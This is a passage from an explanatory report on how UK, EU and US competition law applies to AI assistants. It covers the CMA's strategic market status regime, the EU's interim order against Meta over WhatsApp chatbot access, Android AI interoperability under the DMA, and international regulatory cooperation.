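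The rules for mobile devices are less specific to AI. Since April 2026, Apple has been committed to running a process through which developers can request access to features of its devices. The maker of an AI assistant could use this process, but it offers only a right to ask, which is weaker than a right to access. The CMA was also consulting on requirements about how app developers direct customers to other ways of paying, and planned to consider access to the iPhone's contactless payment chip next.

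Microsoft may be the next company to be given strategic market status. On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed designating its business software, which is used by more than a million UK businesses and public bodies, according to Salvador (2026), in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*. The concerns include bundles, poor compatibility with competing products and barriers to switching. AI makes these more pressing because Microsoft is adding its Copilot assistant to programs that offices already depend on. A company might prefer another assistant but find that it works badly with the company's documents and email, or that Copilot comes in a package the company already pays for. Hayter said the CMA wanted customers to be able to mix AI services from different suppliers. The investigation also covers licensing terms that may discourage customers from running Microsoft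 software on other companies' clouds.

The consultation has closed, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling. If the CMA designates Microsoft, it will have to consult again before imposing any conduct requirement. With Google, the first requirement came about 17 months after the investigation opened. Advance rules are slow to create, though once they exist they may be quicker than a traditional abuse case.

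### Interim measures

An interim measure can stop or change a firm's conduct while an investigation is under way. Coscelli did not discuss interim measures in his Fordham speech, so the proposals from that period are better read as the CMA's institutional position than as his own. In February 2019 its chairman, Andrew Tyrie, asked ministers for interim powers that were easier to use. In 2020 the taskforce recommended that the new unit be able to impose interim measures on SMS firms, and the DMCC Act includes such a power. The UK and EU tests for interim measures differ mainly in the harm an authority has to show.

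| Power | Evidence of a breach | Reason for acting early |
|---|---|---|
| UK Competition Act 1998 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of competition law | Urgent need to prevent significant damage to a person or group, or to protect the public interest |
| UK DMCC Act 2024 | Reasonable grounds to suspect that an SMS firm has breached a conduct requirement | Need to prevent significant damage to a person or group, to keep later enforcement effective, or to protect the public interest |
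| EU Regulation 1/2003 | An infringement "at first sight" | Urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition |

The UK test for interim measures is easier to meet than the EU test, which requires irreparable harm to competition as a whole. The UK also required "serious, irreparable damage" until 2014, when Parliament replaced this with "significant damage", which can be damage to a single company. The European Commission has rarely tried to meet the EU test. According to Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026), a court suspended the Commission's 2001 order against the data company IMS Health, and the next order, against the chipmaker Broadcom, came only in 2019.

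### The WhatsApp order

The Commission used the power again on 9 June 2026, this time over AI. On 15 October 2025 Meta had changed the terms of the interface that businesses use to connect their systems to WhatsApp, banning general-purpose AI assistants other than its own from January 2026. Until then people could message ChatGPT or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke through WhatsApp, and Meta did not charge the providers for access. The Commission opened an investigation in December. In March Meta readmitted its competitors for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee so high that it amounted to another ban.

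*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains how the European Commission applied the test. The Commission found that, at first sight, Meta was dominant in consumer messaging in Europe and had abused that position by closing an interface it had developed and previously opened to others. It considered the matter urgent because newcomers to the market for AI assistants could still challenge large firms at that stage. The Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms. Meta faces fines of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys. The order lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision, or June 2029 at the latest.

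Meta called the order "regulatory overreach", according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). It had argued that assistants did not need WhatsApp to reach users, that their traffic strained its systems and that the fee gave them real access. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected all three arguments in the full decision.

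*Act First, Learn Later*, published on Truth on the Market by the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, raises a broader objection. Authorities in Italy, Brazil and Turkey had also moved against Meta's policy, and none had yet shown in a final decision open to appeal that it harmed competition. A mistaken interim order therefore does harm before any such decision. If Meta's conduct turns out to be lawful, Meta may have carried competitors' traffic without payment for three years. Other companies may also conclude that opening an interface is risky, since they could have trouble closing it later or charging for it.

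Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, answered the objection about timing in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). She said the market could tip before an investigation ended, as digital markets had in the past. She also argued that the burden on Meta was small, because it only had to return to what it had been doing until January. Half of the complainants were American AI companies, which weakens any suggestion that the order was meant to protect European firms.

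Ribera's reasoning is close to Coscelli's 2021 argument that uncertainty should not prevent an authority from acting on mergers. Coscelli is not known to have commented on the WhatsApp order. His 2016 warning about intervening too early would also apply to it, so his general views do not show whether he would support the order.

The case for the order depends largely on whether the harm would be irreparable. ChatGPT has its own app and website and would survive without WhatsApp, while a small assistant that found most of its users there might close in 2026, too early to benefit from a favourable ruling in 2029. But the EU test requires harm to competition, and the failure of a few small firms would meet it only if they, or others like them, were likely to put real pressure on the leaders. Tipping is also harder to establish for chatbots because their network effects are weak. The stronger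 argument for the order is that Meta could put its own assistant in front of WhatsApp's users while keeping competitors out, just as people were forming habits that might be hard to change.

The order is easier to justify for a few months than for three years. A short freeze preserves the situation until the Commission knows more, and Meta can change its terms again if it wins. After three years, the order would look much more like regulation based on a first impression. The Commission could reduce that problem by finishing its investigation well before the three-year limit, but Ribera said only that she hoped for a decision within that time.

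Even interim measures can arrive late. The Commission's order came nearly eight months after Meta announced the policy and nearly five months after the ban took effect. Italy and Brazil had acted sooner, and a complainant cited by Tech Policy Press said the contrast exposed the Commission's delays.

The CMA could not have acted faster under the UK's SMS regime, because it has not designated Meta for any activity and so has no conduct requirement to enforce. It would have had to use its older Competition Act power to impose interim measures. A small AI assistant cut off from most of its users might well have suffered "significant damage", so the CMA could probably have acted on weaker evidence of harm than the Commission needed.

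Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it on the case. Steptoe, another law firm, says Meta may contest urgency and irreparable harm. A ruling on those points would not settle whether the policy was illegal, and there may never be a final decision on that. In the Broadcom case, the Commission accepted commitments from the company a year after the interim order, without establishing an infringement.

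## The UK, EU and US approaches and cooperation among authorities

Companies such as Google and Meta answer to many competition authorities, which may give them different orders about the same product. Coscelli argued that Britain needed its own law for the largest platforms, rather than a single worldwide rulebook, and that its regulator should work closely with authorities abroad.

### How the three systems differ

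The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms connect businesses with consumers. The law presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it has either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and one of its services has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The service must also be a type the law lists, such as a search engine or operating system. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counted seven gatekeepers and 23 services. All gatekeepers face the same duties and have six months after designation to comply.

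The UK writes separate rules for each firm. Sarah Cardell, who succeeded Coscelli at the CMA, described a regime with "no default designations and no broad-brush rules". Cardell (2025), in *Promoting competition and protecting consumers in the digital age*, admitted that this leaves companies unsure whether the CMA will designate them and what it will then require. To reduce the uncertainty, the CMA publishes a "roadmap" of possible measures with each proposed designation.

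The United States has no equivalent of either law. The federal government, the states and private companies can sue under antitrust statutes, and must persuade a court that a firm has monopoly power and has used anticompetitive means to gain or keep it.

| | UK SMS regime | EU DMA | US litigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Firms the CMA designates, one digital activity at a time | Mostly firms above the size thresholds, for listed types of service | Any firm |
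| Duties | Tailored to each firm | Common to all gatekeepers | A general ban on monopolising, with remedies tailored by the court |
| Who must prove what | The CMA must show entrenched market power and strategic significance, then that each requirement is proportionate | A firm above the thresholds must show why it is not a gatekeeper | The plaintiff must show monopoly power and anticompetitive conduct |
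| Speed in a Google case | Search: 17 months from the start of the investigation to the first requirement | AI assistants on Android: 46 months from designation to the planned changes | Search: almost five years from the lawsuit to the ruling on remedies |

ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* explains that under the DMA, the Commission does not have to define a market, establish dominance or demonstrate harmful effects. This removes the slowest parts of a traditional case. In March 2024 the Commission began investigating whether Google favoured its own services in search results and stopped app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers. It imposed fines 28 months later, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). That is slow for a law meant to speed up enforcement, though much faster than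 the seven-year Google Shopping case.

### One AI assistant under three laws

Suppose a company called Orbit makes the operating system on half the phones in Britain, the EU and the United States. It adds an AI assistant that users can start with a spoken word, and that reads the screen and can book a taxi in another app. Competing assistants run as ordinary apps and can do none of this. One competing developer complains in all three places.

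In Britain, the outcome depends on whether the CMA has already designated Orbit's mobile platform. If so, the CMA can propose a requirement that Orbit open the same features to competitors. It would have to consult and show that the requirement was proportionate, and Orbit could argue that keeping the features closed protects users' privacy. For Google search, the CMA took about eight months from designation to the first requirement. Without a designation, the developer would first have to wait for an investigation of up to nine months.

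In the EU, if the Commission had designated Orbit's operating system, the DMA would already require Orbit to give competitors free and effective access to the operating system features that its own services use. The developer would not have to show that Orbit had harmed competition. The duty is general, so the two companies might disagree about what it means for screen access or a wake word. The Commission can then specify the details in a six-month procedure.

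The European Commission gave Google guidance on AI interoperability on Android on 16 July 2026. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says that people will be able to wake a competing assistant by voice and have it carry out tasks in other apps. The changes should start to reach users in July 2027, 18 months after the Commission opened the procedure.

The US claim would be the hardest to win. US courts rarely force even a monopolist to share its own facilities with competitors, a position the Supreme Court reaffirmed in 2004. If Orbit simply kept its features closed, the developer would probably lose. The developer would have a better chance if Orbit had paid phone makers not to install other assistants, because exclusive deals were central to the Justice Department's case against Google.

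The US Department of Justice sued Google in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and its Gemini assistant and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. The lawsuit began two years before ChatGPT was released, so the case shows that a court can adapt a remedy to new technology. But Google appealed in January 2026, and few small developers could wait that long for a remedy.

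The developer therefore has its strongest legal claim in the EU, although the UK might act sooner if it had already designated Orbit. The drawback of the EU approach is that Orbit would have to open its phones even if competing assistants were doing well without the extra access. The UK system guards against that mistake better because the CMA has to justify each requirement.

### What the Android decision gives competitors

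A strong legal claim does not guarantee a useful remedy. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares the Commission's draft measures for Android with the final decision. The final decision keeps 12 of the draft's 13 features, but it lets Google restrict five of them to assistants that pass a certification process, which Google or a body it approves would run. Those five include access to data from other apps and the ability to operate those apps, which are among the most valuable features for a competing assistant. The deadline is August 2027 for most features and August 2028 for the wake word.

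According to Wolters Kluwer, this contradicts the Commission's earlier decision on Apple, which said a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from access. The new criteria are also vague. One requires an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the dangers of software acting on a person's behalf. This is harder for the Commission to check than whether a technical interface works.

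Some test is reasonable, because an assistant that can operate a banking app could do serious damage if a criminal took control of it. But that doesn't justify letting Google decide which of its competitors pass. An independent certifier could apply the same standard with no commercial interest in the result.

### Whether the DMA covers AI assistants

The DMA covers an AI assistant when a gatekeeper builds it into a designated service. The European Commission's *DMA Review* says the Commission already applies the law in such cases. The DMA also helps independent assistants compete. From January 2027, for example, AI chatbots with search functions will be able to obtain data from Google Search.

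A standalone assistant has no DMA duties of its own unless the Commission designates it. The law's list of services includes "virtual assistants", defined broadly enough to cover a chatbot that gives people access to other services. The Commission had designated no virtual assistants by April 2026, when it said it would consider whether some AI services belonged in that category. It saw no need to revise the law.

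The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which deals with risks such as illegal content. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI now has to assess and reduce risks, commission independent audits and give researchers access to data, but it does not have to open ChatGPT to competitors. ChatGPT's search function has about 159 million EU users, far more than the DMA's threshold of 45 million, so its size would not prevent a DMA designation.

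ICLE, the think tank whose blog criticised the WhatsApp order, argues that the DMA is a poor fit for AI because nearly every duty in it grew out of a past case against a large technology company, while the success of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that AI markets are open to newcomers. Their success is good evidence that a new company can build a leading model, but weaker evidence of openness on phones, where even an excellent assistant cannot read the screen or respond to a wake word unless the maker of the operating system allows it.

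### The "rule taker" warning

In 2022 the UK government did not include the law that would give the CMA's new digital unit its powers in the Queen's Speech, which sets out planned legislation. Coscelli, who was about to leave the CMA, criticised the delay in an interview with the Financial Times. He said Britain had been "ahead of the European legislation" but had fallen behind. Silicon UK's *CMA Boss Warns UK ‘Falling Behind EU’ On Tech Regulation* quotes him as saying that without its own rules, "in practice we become a rule taker because of the cost of divergence".

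He reasoned that companies were already spending money to comply with EU law. A company that has redesigned a product for the EU will resist a different British rule because it would require a second redesign. The later Britain acts, the more pressure it faces to copy the EU. City A.M.'s *UK to take ‘back seat’ as EU leads the way* reported that Lauren O'Brien of Linklaters partly agreed and expected companies to concentrate on Brussels. Camilla de Coverly of Coadec, which represents start-ups, thought the British plan was "more nuanced" and that the EU would always have more influence because its market is bigger.

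The warning was right about timing, since gatekeepers had to follow the DMA from March 2024 but the CMA did not impose its first conduct requirement until June 2026. It was less accurate about countries without rules. In 2024, Apple allowed alternative app stores on iPhones only in the EU. A company that can limit a change to one region has little reason to extend it, so a country without its own law may get no protection.

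Coscelli himself made a similar point in a podcast by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb that year. He defended the CMA's independence from the European Commission after Brexit, saying that a company such as Meta might meet EU standards without automatically meeting British consumer standards. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the "rule taker" argument, in which EU rules spread to Britain by themselves. Both remarks still support a British law, because without one Britain would either follow rules it had not written or have no rules.

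Independence also brought the CMA more work. Coscelli told the Financial Times that he had "underestimated" the complexity of the cases it took over from Brussels. At any time it had six or seven cases on the scale of Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm. On the podcast he praised the CMA's merger work but criticised the length of its antitrust cases, according to Competition Policy International's *Outgoing CMA Chief Is Anxious Over the Future Of UK Antitrust Regulation*. That criticism strengthens his case for advance rules, since it suggests the CMA would not have dealt with the platforms quickly under its older powers.

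### Cooperation without identical rules

Coscelli made his fullest case for international cooperation at the end of the Bannerman lecture. Authorities in the EU, Britain, Germany and Australia faced the same problems and had all concluded that the largest platforms needed rules set in advance. He said the task now was "to achieve coherence". Authorities should share information and recognise and manage their differences, but their rules need not be identical. He therefore wanted the CMA's digital unit to be able to exchange information with competition and consumer agencies abroad.

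He compared this with banking. Large international banks follow different requirements in different countries, he said, but supervision can still work because the supervisors share an objective, financial stability, and cooperate closely.

Bank supervisors have much more developed arrangements for international cooperation than competition authorities do. Since 1974 the Basel Committee has brought them together to agree minimum standards, such as how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The supervisors of a large bank also meet regularly in a group devoted to that bank. The Basel standards are not legally binding, and countries often adopt them late or with changes, but they give countries a common starting point. Competition authorities exchange ideas through the OECD and the International Competition Network, but they have no agreed minimum rules for platforms and no permanent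 joint group that supervises Google.

Governments' incentives to cooperate also differ between bank supervision and competition enforcement. A bank failure in New York can threaten banks in London within days, so each country benefits when the others supervise their banks strictly. If an American platform overcharges British advertisers, Britain bears the cost and much of the profit goes to American shareholders. The US government may want to stop the same conduct at home, but it has less reason to welcome a British order against an American company.

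Coscelli's comparison works better for technical remedies. In the EU, Google now has to build ways for competing assistants to use Android's features. After applying its own legal test, the CMA could require Google to offer the same access in Britain, and Google would not need to design a second system. Authorities could also share their findings on whether the access works.

### Cooperation among UK regulators

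Regulators within one country can also give a company conflicting instructions. In July 2020, the CMA, then led by Coscelli, formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum with the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces privacy law. The Financial Conduct Authority joined as a full member in 2021.

Such a forum is useful partly because competition and privacy aims can conflict. Making Google share search data helps its competitors, but it could reveal what people have searched for. A privacy measure that stops outside companies from tracking people could strengthen Google, which has plenty of its own data. The CMA and the ICO discussed these tensions in a joint statement in May 2021.

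Google planned to remove third-party cookies, small files that advertisers use to follow people between websites, from its Chrome browser. The CMA obtained commitments that Google would not design the replacement to favour its own advertising business. Google dropped the last version of the plan in April 2025, and the CMA then proposed to end the commitments, according to the 2025 compendium by the G7 competition authorities.

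The forum cannot overrule its members, and each regulator keeps its own legal duties. But they all work under laws made by the same Parliament, which can settle conflicts they cannot resolve themselves. No international body can settle a conflict between the CMA and the European Commission.

### The joint statements on AI

The CMA began building international cooperation on digital markets while Coscelli ran it. In 2021, when Britain chaired the G7, the CMA brought the members' competition authorities together, and they published their first compendium of national approaches. They have updated it three times since.

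AI became a main subject of cooperation among authorities in 2024. In July the CMA, the European Commission and the two US antitrust agencies issued a joint statement on foundation models, warning of much the same three risks the CMA had identified in April. In October the G7 authorities met in Italy and added a concern about large companies "acquiring critical talent", according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Key takeaways from the G7 Competition Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They also supported making it easier to switch between AI systems and called for timely intervention while the technology was still young.

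None of these statements is binding. An authority that signed them does not have to open a case, share evidence or accept another authority's findings. In the July statement, the authorities said expressly that each authority's decisions would remain independent. The statements can still warn companies what to expect and help officials recognise the same problem in different countries, but those benefits are hard to measure.

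The authorities agreed about the risks of AI partnerships, but their powers to act still depended on national law. The CMA was able to review Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff. Several EU countries could not, so they asked the Commission to do it, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled against such referrals in another case. Germany's authority found that it had no jurisdiction over Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because OpenAI did too little business in Germany. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered five companies to provide information about their AI partnerships, which helped it study the deals but did not determine whether they were lawful.

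The 2025 compendium reports continuing work on AI in several countries, including studies by the French and Japanese authorities. It calls international engagement "essential" but proposes no common rules. The G7 competition authorities attribute the argument for coordinating competition, privacy and other policies to "some jurisdictions", which suggests that they did not all agree.

### American objections and British caution

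By February 2025 three of the four officials who had signed the July 2024 statement had left office, including both Americans. That month the White House issued a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that it considered unfair to American companies, and named the DMA among the laws it would examine. In August President Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes or digital market rules with tariffs and limits on chip exports.

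The US government has continued its own cases against large technology companies, so it does not oppose all action against them. But the threats weaken Coscelli's assumption that authorities can manage their differences through constructive cooperation. A competition authority can discuss evidence with its American counterpart, but it has no say over tariffs, and its own government may worry about the cost to other industries.

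British policy changed for domestic reasons too. In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chairman, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, as part of a drive for economic growth. The government then published a draft "strategic steer" on the CMA's priorities, asking it to support growth and investment, favour action with a clear and direct effect in the UK, and think carefully about when to take up global issues.

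Cardell explained in March 2025 what this meant for digital markets. The CMA would be less likely to act if another authority's action "effectively addresses any UK concerns". In other cases it might copy a remedy that had worked abroad or design its own. This approach could save companies and the CMA much duplicated work, and is compatible with Coscelli's idea of coherence. It also means Britain may sometimes choose to be the rule taker he warned about, even though it now has its own law.

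The policy works only if the foreign remedy reaches people in Britain. The Commission's Android decision does not require Google to give competing assistants the same access in Britain. Companies may also hold products back because of foreign rules. In June 2026 Apple said it would not launch its new Siri assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU because of the DMA, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026). Waiting lets the CMA see whether the EU's approach brings people more choice or mainly delays new products. But if it succeeds, British developers and users will have gone without its benefits in the meantime.
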